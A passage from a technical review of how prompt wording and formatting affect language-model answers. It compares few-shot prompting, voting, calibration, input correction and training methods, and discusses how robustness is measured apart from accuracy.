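| Input correction | A repaired version of the question | 2 | Damage to the question |

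None of the studies below tests all of these on the same model with the same perturbations, so they don't give a direct ranking.

### Few-shot examples

A solved example shows the model what to do and what an answer should look like, so the exact wording of the instruction should matter less. Few-shot prompting needs no extra model calls, but the examples make every prompt longer. In *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025), prompts for multiple-choice algebra questions with misspelled words averaged 138 tokens without examples and 657 with worked examples.

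In 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues calculated POSIX, their index of how much a response's probability depends on the prompt, for four small models on MMLU. The table shows how POSIX changed when they added one solved example. A lower POSIX means more stability.

| Model | Spelling | Template | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.083 → 0.026 | 1.120 → 0.513 | 0.160 → 0.035 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.082 → 0.048 | 0.809 → 0.357 | 0.135 → 0.064 |
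| Mistral-7B | 0.065 → 0.042 | 1.222 → 0.200 | 0.108 → 0.046 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.105 → 0.087 | 1.464 → 1.387 | 0.126 → 0.085 |

Adding one example to the prompt lowered all twelve sensitivity values. For Mistral-7B, changing the template altered a response's probability by a factor of about 3.4 per token with no examples and 1.2 with one. But Mistral-7B-Instruct remained almost as sensitive to the template as before, and its sensitivity value was still 1.101 with three examples. Second and third examples generally made little further difference.

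Some of this improvement may be in the format of the replies. An example shows the model what comes after the option letter, which could make the rest of the five-token response vary less without making the choice of option more stable.

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues report that padding lowered performance by up to 27.34% when the prompt contained examples, while the largest average loss from padding without examples was 21.6 points. These results seem to conflict with those of Chatterjee and colleagues, but both can be true because the studies measured different things. Chatterjee and colleagues didn't put quotation marks or line breaks around the whole prompt, and their index ignores whether answers are right. They also report averages, while 27.34% is the worst case.

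Examples can produce a larger loss partly by raising the clean accuracy, which leaves more room to fall. But when the prompt was in quotation marks, examples also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, from 21.9% to 10.7%. One possible reason is that the examples set up a strict pattern in which a letter follows the last line of each question, and the quotation marks break that pattern where the model has to answer.

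The choice of score can also reverse the conclusion about few-shot examples within a single experiment. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested four base models (models without instruction tuning) on 11 datasets, with 5 to 15 templates each. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct answer, measured by ROUGE-L. The table gives the scores on the worst and best template, averaged over the datasets.

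| Model | No examples: worst, best | Gap | Four examples: worst, best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.025, 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.296, 0.579 | 0.283 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.191, 0.640 | 0.449 | 0.469, 0.769 | 0.300 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.030, 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.056, 0.291 | 0.235 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.024, 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.211, 0.483 | 0.272 |

Few-shot examples improved performance on the worst template for all four models, but widened the gap between the best and worst templates for three of them. Worst-template performance is a more useful measure of robustness here than the gap, because the models that had small gaps without examples failed on nearly every template. The test also favored few-shot prompting, since the examples came from the same test sets as the questions.

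### What voting can and can't do

Self-consistency, the usual form of voting over samples, has the model answer the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero and selects the most common final answer. Voting over templates inserts the question into several templates and takes one answer from each.

Suppose a model answers a question several times independently, giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. In a majority vote over five samples, the first answer wins if it appears at least three times, which has a probability of 0.84. The last column of the table shows the probability that two separate votes agree.

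| Samples per vote | Accuracy if the common answer is right | Accuracy if the common answer is wrong | Agreement between two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 73% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 86% |

Voting over more samples raises agreement by the same amount whether the most common answer is right or wrong. If that answer is right for half the questions in a benchmark and wrong for the rest, agreement can rise greatly while accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however many samples the researchers take.

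Voting over samples can make a model more sensitive to the template. Suppose one template produces 16:15 in 70% of samples and 16:05 in the rest, while another template produces the reverse. A single answer from each template matches 42% of the time. If each template gets its own vote of 11 samples, the results match only 14% of the time, because each vote usually returns its template's more common answer. Self-consistency reduces the random variation between samples, which may have been hiding the effect of the wording. It has no effect with greedy decoding, since every sample is the same.

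Voting over templates does help with sensitivity to wording, provided that the templates fail on different questions. In the earlier example of five templates that each fail on a different question, a majority vote gets all five questions right. If all the templates fail on the same question, voting can't help.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, measured how often real templates behave like those five. For each dataset, the thesis compares two gaps:

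interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template overall / average gap on a single question)

The fraction is 0 if one template is best and another worst on every question. It is 1 for the five templates because they are equally accurate overall but differ on every question. Across the same four models after various kinds of training, the average was 54%. The fraction was above 70% for most models on ANLI, which tests whether one text follows from another, but only about 15% on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions where a few templates did badly throughout. Choosing one good template is therefore reasonable for HellaSwag, while voting has more room to help on datasets like ANLI.

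### A comparison on 52 tasks

The broadest comparison of such methods is *When Punctuation Matters* by Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025). They tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 tasks with two to four possible answers. Each task had up to 1,000 questions. They varied only the format, such as capital letters, separators, spaces and the numbering of options, and measured the spread in accuracy over ten formats.

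The baseline was few-shot prompting with two fixed examples, written in the same format as the question. They compared it with four main methods:

- **Batch Calibration** corrects a model's general preference for certain options by subtracting each option's average log-probability over a batch of questions.
- **Template Ensembles** average the probability of each option over several formats. This is a form of voting in which confident answers count for more.
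- **Sensitivity-Aware Decoding** replaces random tokens in the input, measures how much the prediction varies, and penalises options whose probability is unstable.
- **LoRA with format augmentation** trains the model on questions in many formats. LoRA is a cheap form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights.

For each model, the researchers tested whether a method's average spread over the 52 tasks differed significantly from the baseline's.

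| Method | Accuracy compared with few-shot | Models with a lower spread | Extra calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Higher on all eight models | 6 of 8 | None |
| Template Ensembles | Lower | 4 of 8 | One per added format |
| LoRA with augmentation | Much higher | 1 of 8 (1 worse, 6 ties) | None after training |

Batch Calibration did best and added almost no computation. LoRA was more accurate because it was trained with correct answers, and training it on many formats hardly reduced its sensitivity to format.

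Template Ensembles lost accuracy because a single bad format could pull the average probability of the right answer down too far. For example, suppose there are two options, and three formats give the right one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. The average is 0.42, so the ensemble chooses the wrong option. A majority vote would choose the right one, because two of the three formats give it a probability above 0.5.

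Seleznyov and colleagues used majority voting for two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, partly because it doesn't require the probability of each answer option. The test covered ten of the 52 tasks. Both models have since been replaced by their developers.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, few-shot | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
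| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 62.4% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot with voting | 62.5% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3, few-shot | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3, few-shot with voting | 74.2% | 2.8 points |

Voting reduced the average spread by about 40% and lowered it in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The average reduction was only 1.4 to 1.7 points because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were already fairly stable, although the spread without voting still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, which fits the calculation above if voting made about as many wrong answers stable as right ones. Voting also means paying for several calls per question.

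How much accuracy varied across formats also depended on how the models gave their answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was 16 points when the model generated its answer as text and 1.5 points when the researchers picked the option with the highest probability. Accuracy was less stable with generated text for all eight models. Hua and colleagues had found the reverse for a Gemma-2 model, whose accuracy was far steadier when a judge read its full replies than when option probabilities were compared. The marking could explain the difference, because Seleznyov and colleagues required generated answers to match the correct one exactly, so a right answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong.

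### What survived a change in the data

Seleznyov and colleagues then changed the data in three ways. First, they removed questions until one answer was correct for 90% of those that remained. They ranked the methods, with 1 being best, by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, unlike accuracy, isn't high for a model that always chooses the most common answer.

| Method | Average rank, original data | Average rank, unbalanced data |
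|---|---|---|
| LoRA with augmentation | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Few-shot baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template Ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-Aware Decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch Calibration did worse than the plain few-shot baseline. It treats any general preference for an option as bias, but the preference is justified if that option is usually right. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 on a typical film review and 0.6 on a particular one. The log-probabilities for that review are −0.51 for "positive" and −0.92 for "negative". Subtracting the typical values of −0.36 and −1.20 gives −0.15 and +0.28, so the method changes the answer to "negative". This is sensible if half the reviews are positive, but it will often be a mistake if 90% are.

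The ranks measure answer quality, so they don't show whether Batch Calibration still reduced the spread. A user who knows roughly how common each answer is could take that into account, but in many applications nobody knows this in advance.

The second change, which applied only to LoRA, was to test on formats that combined elements from training in new ways, such as a separator and a numbering style that had not appeared together. This made little difference to accuracy or robustness, but LoRA had hardly reduced the spread before the change, so there was little robustness to lose.

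When LoRA was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its accuracy fell below the few-shot baseline. LoRA's advantage therefore depended on training data that resembled the test data, while the few-shot baseline needed only two examples.

### Correcting the input first

Voting leaves the damage in a question untouched. Robustness of Prompting (RoP), the method of Mu and colleagues, tries to repair the question before the model answers it. It has a preparation stage, which happens once for each kind of noise, and two model calls for each question:

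1. A model damages some training questions, which produces pairs of damaged and original text.
2. It sees several of these pairs and writes an instruction that would turn the damaged text into the original, such as "correct the spelling errors".
3. It corrects a set of damaged questions with this instruction, then sees them with their answers and writes a second instruction for solving such questions.
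4. For each new question, the first call applies the correction instruction.
5. The second call answers the corrected question using the solving instruction.

In their main experiment, Mu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on six sets of maths problems. GPT-4o wrote the instructions and the damaged questions. They tested standard prompting (the question alone), chain-of-thought with worked examples, and two methods that search for a better prompt. APE has a model propose instructions and keeps the best, and PromptAgent refines a prompt over many rounds.

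Standard prompting scored 84.3% on the clean questions. The table gives average accuracy on the damaged ones.

| Noise | Standard | Chain-of-thought | APE | PromptAgent | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| Lookalike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 80.2% |
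| Words with the same sound | 72.2% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant facts added | 58.9% | 58.4% | 62.4% | 52.0% | 74.0% |

RoP had the highest average under every kind of noise. It led chain-of-thought by 15.6 points when the noise was irrelevant facts and by at most 2.7 points under the other kinds.

These accuracies on noisy input don't show how much each method lost, because Mu and colleagues report clean accuracy only for standard prompting (84.3%) and subtract every method's noisy accuracy from it. On MultiArith, one of the six sets, chain-of-thought scored 96.3% with scrambled letters, while standard prompting scored 90.5% on clean text. Chain-of-thought almost certainly had a higher clean accuracy than that, so it lost more than the paper's figures suggest. The same is probably true of RoP, which scored 95.0% with scrambled letters.

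With "standard" prompting, the model was evidently writing out its reasoning without being asked, so this isn't direct prompting. On the algebra questions with scrambled letters, replies to standard prompts averaged 490 tokens, slightly more than the 447 for chain-of-thought.

RoP used a correction instruction matched to the type of noise, an advantage an ordinary user wouldn't have. The instruction for misspelled questions was to correct the spelling, and the instruction for questions with irrelevant facts was to remove extraneous details. A real system would have to identify the type of noise first or use one instruction for all inputs.

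The wrong correction can lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, irrelevant facts lowered standard prompting's accuracy only from 77.6% to 74.8%. RoP scored 70.8% on the same questions, perhaps because it removed details that the model needed.

Harm to clean questions would matter even more if most questions were clean. With scrambled letters, RoP was 4.7 points more accurate than standard prompting. If 5% of users' questions were damaged in this way, the gain in overall accuracy would be about 0.24 points. A loss of 0.25 points on the other 95% would cancel that gain.

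### Which part of the correction helps?

Mu and colleagues also tested the parts of RoP separately. The table shows the results for scrambled letters.

| Method | Algebra (AQUA) | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 57.9% | 69.1% | 89.2% |
| Solving instruction only | 57.9% | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| Correct and answer in one call | 53.2% | 69.1% | 83.7% |
| Correction only | 61.0% | 73.8% | 94.7% |
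| Full RoP | 63.0% | 73.9% | 95.3% |

Correction alone provided most of the benefit, and possibly all of it on GSM8K, where the paper's main results list full RoP at 72.9% instead of 73.9%. Asking the model to correct the question and answer it in the same call was no better than standard prompting on GSM8K and worse on the other two sets. So correction seems to work better as a separate step, at least for a model as old as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

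An ordinary spelling checker is an alternative that needs no model calls. It improved on standard prompting in five of six tests but always did worse than RoP. On SingleEq it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, probably because it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the wrong dictionary word.

RoP helped stronger models less. On the algebra set, it raised the average accuracy of GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini, which are also outdated, by 1.3 to 3.8 points over standard prompting, depending on the noise, compared with 5.1 to 17.7 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The set has only 254 questions, so one answer changes a single model's accuracy by 0.4 points, and the smallest gains could easily be chance.

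RoP uses fewer tokens per question when more questions share the preparation. With scrambled letters, the paper reports 1,493 tokens per question for RoP, compared with 628 for standard prompting and 8,875 for PromptAgent. About 700 of RoP's 1,493 tokens are each question's share of writing the two instructions. The two calls themselves used about 795 tokens per question, so over many thousands of questions RoP would use only about 27% more tokens than standard prompting. Five-sample voting would use roughly five times as many tokens as a single answer.

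### Training as an alternative

Training can make the model itself more robust without adding computation for each question. It requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, so it isn't a prompting method, but it is a useful comparison.

In September 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained their four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of tasks. The simplest version of the training used one template per dataset. In another, the model saw each question in several templates, mixed at random.

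A third version, PPCL, trains for agreement directly by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever two templates lead to different output probabilities, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The usual objective still rewards correct answers, so the model can't do well on the combined objective by always giving the same answer. The table shows ROUGE-L averaged over all templates, with the score for the worst template in brackets. Both versions with several templates used only templates that expect the same answer.

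| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, four examples | 0.457 (0.296) | 0.660 (0.469) | 0.192 (0.056) | 0.375 (0.211) |
| One template | 0.514 (0.308) | 0.634 (0.416) | 0.479 (0.210) | 0.639 (0.519) |
| Several templates, mixed | 0.549 (0.416) | 0.663 (0.477) | 0.531 (0.311) | 0.634 (0.473) |
| Agreement penalty (PPCL) | 0.521 (0.368) | 0.659 (0.480) | 0.531 (0.316) | 0.649 (0.470) |

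PPCL, which trains for agreement, did not lower the average score on any model compared with training on one template. Against training on mixed templates, the fairer comparison, it was worse on Qwen3-0.6B, better on Llama3.1-8B and about the same on the other two models. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on several templates, with no consistent benefit from the agreement penalty.

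PPCL's penalty reduced the divergence between templates only on tasks used in training. On new questions from those tasks, PPCL gave Llama3.2-1B the lowest divergence of any method, 0.024 for the first token of the answer. On unfamiliar tasks the divergence was 0.088, higher than the 0.070 for training on one template.

On Qwen3-8B, few-shot prompting with four examples beat training on one template and came close to the best trained versions. It was far behind on the two Llama models, which had trouble following the answer format without training. None of the training methods came close to removing the effect of the template. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst template was 40% to 57% of the average score, depending on the method.

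Seleznyov and colleagues also combined an agreement penalty with LoRA. This gave lower accuracy and a higher spread than LoRA with format augmentation alone on every model they tested it on.

Sadrieh's thesis, submitted in July 2026, is less favourable to PPCL than the September paper. On both Qwen models, PPCL did worse on every measure than training on each dataset's first template. The choice of baseline could explain some of the disagreement, because a training method can look helpful or harmful depending on which single template it is compared with. On Qwen3-8B, training on the first template instead of the third changed the average score by 8.4 points, more than any difference between training methods in that model's table.

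The thesis also introduces Prompt-TIES, a method that works on the training updates. During training, each template raises or lowers each of the model's weights. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates changed 57% of the weights in opposite directions, so averaging them cancelled part of the update. Prompt-TIES drops the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the templates that agree with it.

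Sadrieh measured how much the score on each question varied between templates, leaving out questions that the model failed on every template. Prompt-TIES roughly halved this variance on the two small models. It reduced accuracy somewhat on Llama3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B, where it was among the most accurate methods. It had no such advantage on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

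Leaving out the questions that always fail keeps a useless model from getting a perfect score, but a model can still improve its score by becoming consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers one question correctly on every template and another on half of them. The variances are 0 and 0.25, for an average of 0.125. If training makes the second question wrong on every template, it drops out of the calculation and the average improves to 0. Sadrieh found a case like this among six unstable questions inspected by hand. Prompt-TIES made the model give the same answer on every template for four of them, and at least one of those four answers was wrong.

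## Is robustness anything more than accuracy?

Several of the methods compared so far made answers both more accurate and more stable. If stability always rose with accuracy, there would be little reason to measure it separately. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues come close to this view in a February 2026 paper. They conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, so it may need less study in its own right. They also suggest that very high accuracy is a good sign that a model is ready for use on that task.

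The evidence comes from nine open models and six datasets, with 100 questions from each dataset. The models answered 24 versions of each question, and the main measure of robustness was unanimity, the share of questions that got the same answer on every version.

Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in unanimity. The slope was 1.05, so when accuracy was 10 points higher, unanimity was on average about 10.5 points higher. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a dataset of 132,000 prompt variations, where prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed.

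The 92.4% mostly reflects differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, to 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. About 87% of the variance in accuracy is between datasets and only 13% is between models on the same dataset, as calculated from the published accuracies. The correlation therefore mainly shows that models are much more accurate and stable on film reviews than on graduate-level science. It doesn't show which of two prompting methods is more stable on the same questions, which the study couldn't test because every version used few-shot prompting and asked for only the final answer.

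### The chance baseline

Part of the correlation between accuracy and unanimity is automatic, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this with their chance baseline. It gives every question and every version the same probability p of a right answer, so

baseline unanimity = p²⁴

For an accuracy of 0.95, the baseline is about 0.29. On average, the models' unanimity was 43 points above the baseline on IMDB and 63 points above it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers conclude that the models are much more robust than high accuracy would make them by chance.

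However, the questions in a real benchmark aren't equally difficult. The table shows three invented models, all with an accuracy of 0.95 over 24 versions.

| How the errors are distributed | Accuracy | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Every question is right with probability 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 90% of questions are always right, 10% are right half the time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 95% of questions are always right, 5% are always wrong | 0.95 | 1.00 |

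The last row assumes that the model repeats the same wrong answer, which always happens when there are only two options. The second model guesses on every question it finds hard, yet it beats the baseline by 61 points. Beating the baseline may therefore show only that errors are concentrated on the harder questions, as they are on almost any test.

A better baseline would be how often 24 runs of a single version of each question are unanimous. It would preserve the differences in difficulty between questions and account for the randomness of sampling, since the models ran at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6.

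### How far accuracy determines agreement

High accuracy guarantees high agreement no matter how the errors are distributed, because correct answers to the same question always match. The table shows the lowest possible agreement over 24 versions when every wrong answer to a question is different.

| Average accuracy | Lowest unanimity | Lowest pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 76% | 98% |
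| 97% | 28% | 94% |
| 95% | 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 24% |
| 20% | 0% | 3% |

The highest possible agreement is 100% in every row, because a method can give the same wrong answer each time. Agreement has to be high when accuracy is 99%, but it can be almost anything when accuracy is 20%.

The six datasets contain few results at low accuracy, but ToRR, a second source that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use, includes some. ToRR is a benchmark of ten table-reading datasets, and they report a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness at the dataset level. On one of the datasets, FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 0.63. The most accurate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 47% and 0.59. The correlation between accuracy and robustness works out at −0.11 across all 14 models and 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B. ToRR's robustness score is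 1 minus the average range of a question's marks across its versions, so a model that fails every version of a question counts as perfectly robust on it.

In other studies too, some weak models were more consistent than more accurate ones. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which used clinical questions, Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on every dataset (0.845 to 0.888) and the lowest accuracy (33.0% to 43.5%). On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen3 0.6B got 0.0% of questions right and gave at least two different results on 8% of them, while the larger Qwen3 1.7B got 1.1% right and gave at least two different results on 47%.

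Faghih and colleagues measured a reliability gap, which is the difference between how many questions a model answers correctly on at least one wording and how many it answers correctly on all of them. The gap was widest for models of intermediate accuracy and narrower for the strongest ones. One would expect this if weak models fail consistently, strong models succeed consistently, and models in between have the most questions that they answer correctly on some wordings but not others.

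Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recognise that consistently failing a question isn't robust behaviour. In an appendix, they separate questions that always succeed from those that always fail, and find that counting only the successes gives nearly the same results as counting both. But the share of questions answered correctly in every version can't exceed accuracy, so the two would tend to rise together anyway.

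### Equal accuracy, unequal stability

The best counter-evidence comes from two of OpenAI's open models in the same study, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Their accuracy on BoolQ differed by only one point, but the larger model was unanimous on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions per model, the 95% interval for this 22-point difference runs from about 9 to 35 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, the two models differed by 6 points in accuracy and 40 in unanimity.

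Both models were about 94% accurate on BoolQ, with roughly 144 wrong answers each out of 2,400. The larger model's answer changed on 22 questions and the smaller model's on 44. The smaller model's errors were spread over more questions.

A less accurate model can also be more stable. Llama 4 Scout was 88% accurate on BoolQ, six points below gpt-oss-20b. But its unanimity was about 75% (70 points above the chance baseline), compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b.

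Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that models can differ in this way, but consider the differences small compared with the overall trend. That view is reasonable for predicting which tasks models will handle consistently. It is less helpful for choosing between two models or prompting methods with similar accuracy on one task, because the trend predicts no difference between them and the actual difference can exceed 20 points.

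### Does a larger model help?

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found no general rule that larger models are more robust. Larger models are usually more accurate, so they would also be more robust if robustness simply followed accuracy. The study tested 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. It perturbed the inputs either by replacing words with synonyms or by rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive.

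On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for rearranging sentences. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy to synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the logarithm of model size. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less. The correlation was −0.47 on SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, and −0.67 on AMEGA, which scores long answers to clinical questions.

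The MMLU result depends heavily on measuring losses in percentage points, because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Gemma 3 270M started at 13.3%, which is worse than guessing. The last column of the table shows how much of its accuracy above chance each model kept when words were replaced with synonyms.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Share above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
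| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 83% |

The largest Gemma model lost more than three times as many points as the smallest one in the table, but both kept about the same share of their accuracy above chance. On this second measure, size made almost no difference among the Gemma models and helped slightly among the Llama models. The data therefore don't show that larger models are more fragile on MMLU.

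Some of the synonyms may also have made the questions harder to answer. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". This change could cause a model that knew the standard term to answer incorrectly, but it would not lower the accuracy of a model that was already guessing.

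Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, compared 11 models on business tasks such as summarising support cases. A judge model decided whether a perturbation had changed the content of each output. If it had, the researchers checked whether any measure of quality had changed too:

score = 1 − (share of outputs with changed content × share of those with changed quality)

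Larger models scored higher within each family. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5 Nano scored 84.4, GPT-5 Mini 88.6 and GPT-5.2 91.0. Size was a poor predictor of the score between families. Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5, although they are the same size.

Ministral 3 8B also scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-OSS 120B. This is weak evidence that the smaller model is more robust, because the larger model's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over five runs. Perturbations changed the content of each model's outputs in about 29% of cases. Ministral scored higher because the quality ratings of its outputs changed less often when the content did. The formula penalizes improvements in quality as well as losses, so a model that writes equally poor summaries every time can score well.

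*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no significant correlation between a model's size and the gap between its best and worst accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks. But with only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

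The benefit of size also varies with the perturbation. In *FLUKE* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had an "unrobustness" score of 10% for misspellings in maths problems, compared with 2% for both the 70B and 405B versions. For changes involving negation, the three models scored 22%, 17% and 18% respectively.

### Measuring robustness beyond accuracy

Image-classification researchers faced the same problem and developed a measure called effective robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model's accuracy falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a changed one, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the changed test, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. Ranking the models by accuracy on the changed test would confuse their robustness with their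 general ability.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models. For models trained without any special attention to robustness, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on a newly collected set of photographs almost perfectly. They fitted a trend line to these models and defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy that the trend line predicts

A positive value means that a model does better on the changed test than expected from its standard accuracy. The line was fitted to the log-odds of accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy p, because accuracy can't rise above 100%.

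To apply the same idea to prompting methods, researchers could run direct prompting on several models, with clean and noisy questions, and fit the line to the results. Suppose noise lowers the log-odds by 0.4 at every level of accuracy. The figures below are invented.

| Method | Clean | Noisy | Points lost | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 80.0% | 72.8% | 7.2 | 72.8% | 0 |
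| Chain-of-thought | 90.0% | 84.0% | 6.0 | 85.8% | −1.8 |
| Input correction | 78.0% | 74.0% | 4.0 | 70.4% | +3.6 |
| Always answers A | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 | 18.3% | +6.7 |

Chain-of-thought loses fewer points to noise than direct prompting, but more than the 4.2 points expected of a method with 90% clean accuracy. Its effective robustness is therefore negative, even though it is the most accurate method on noisy questions. Input correction is less accurate than chain-of-thought but loses fewer points to noise than its clean accuracy would suggest.

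Always answering A gets the best effective robustness, for two reasons. First, the line continues below 25%, which makes no sense for four-option questions, so researchers should fit it to accuracy above chance. Second, effective robustness doesn't reward accuracy itself. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the changed test with a method minus the accuracy without it. Compared with direct prompting, relative robustness is +11.2 points for chain-of-thought, +1.2 for input correction and −47.8 for always answering A. A useful method should have positive values on both measures, and only input correction does here.

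The two measures can also disagree in practice. On one test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. They resisted small changes better than expected for their accuracy, but the training had made them less accurate overall.

We can roughly apply this calculation to the Brittlebench experiment by Romanou and colleagues, in which chain-of-thought reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy loss from noise by 0.41 points. If noise lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount for both methods, chain-of-thought's higher clean accuracy accounts for all but 0.09 points of that reduction. However, one pair of accuracies can't establish a trend, and a line fitted across several models might give a different answer.

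### Matching accuracy

Another approach avoids the trend line by comparing methods at the same clean accuracy. Researchers can run each method several times on the clean questions with the same model, estimate its solve rate on each question, and compare two methods' losses only on questions where their solve rates are about equal.

Comparing methods only on questions they both solve requires separate clean runs for choosing the questions and for measuring the loss. If a method solves a question 50% of the time and gets it right in the selection run, it has a 50% chance of getting it wrong in the next run even without a perturbation, and this would look like a loss. Matching also leaves out questions that only one method can solve, so the result may not apply to the whole benchmark.

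Agreement scores require a different adjustment. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, asked models the same factual questions in different languages and compared the answers in pairs. They sorted the pairs into those with two right answers, one or none, then calculated

expected agreement = sum over the three groups of (old method's agreement in the group × new method's share of pairs in the group)

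This is the agreement the new method would have if it changed only how often answers were right. Any agreement above that needs another explanation.

Here is an invented example.

| Pair of answers | Old method: share | Old method: agreement | New method: share | New method: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| One right | 20% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

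The old method's overall agreement is 62%. The new method's expected agreement is 65% + 0.4 × 20%, or 73%, but its actual agreement is 77%. Higher accuracy therefore explains 11 of the 15 points gained and leaves 4 unexplained.

Diskind and colleagues applied this to a method that works through each question in a fixed set of languages and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for answering directly in the language of the question, and its agreement was 6 points higher than expected. A method that needs less computation, in which the model chose one language to reason in, exceeded its expected agreement by 4.3 points. Both results were statistically significant and show that a prompting method can affect stability separately from accuracy.

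The extra agreement isn't necessarily desirable. Two right answers to a factual question nearly always agree, and a right answer nearly always disagrees with a wrong one, so most of the extra agreement probably comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong. In the invented example, all 4 points come from repeated errors. Voting over a fixed set of languages could easily have this effect, because a question goes through the same languages whether it is asked in French or Japanese, so it tends to get the same majority answer, right or wrong.
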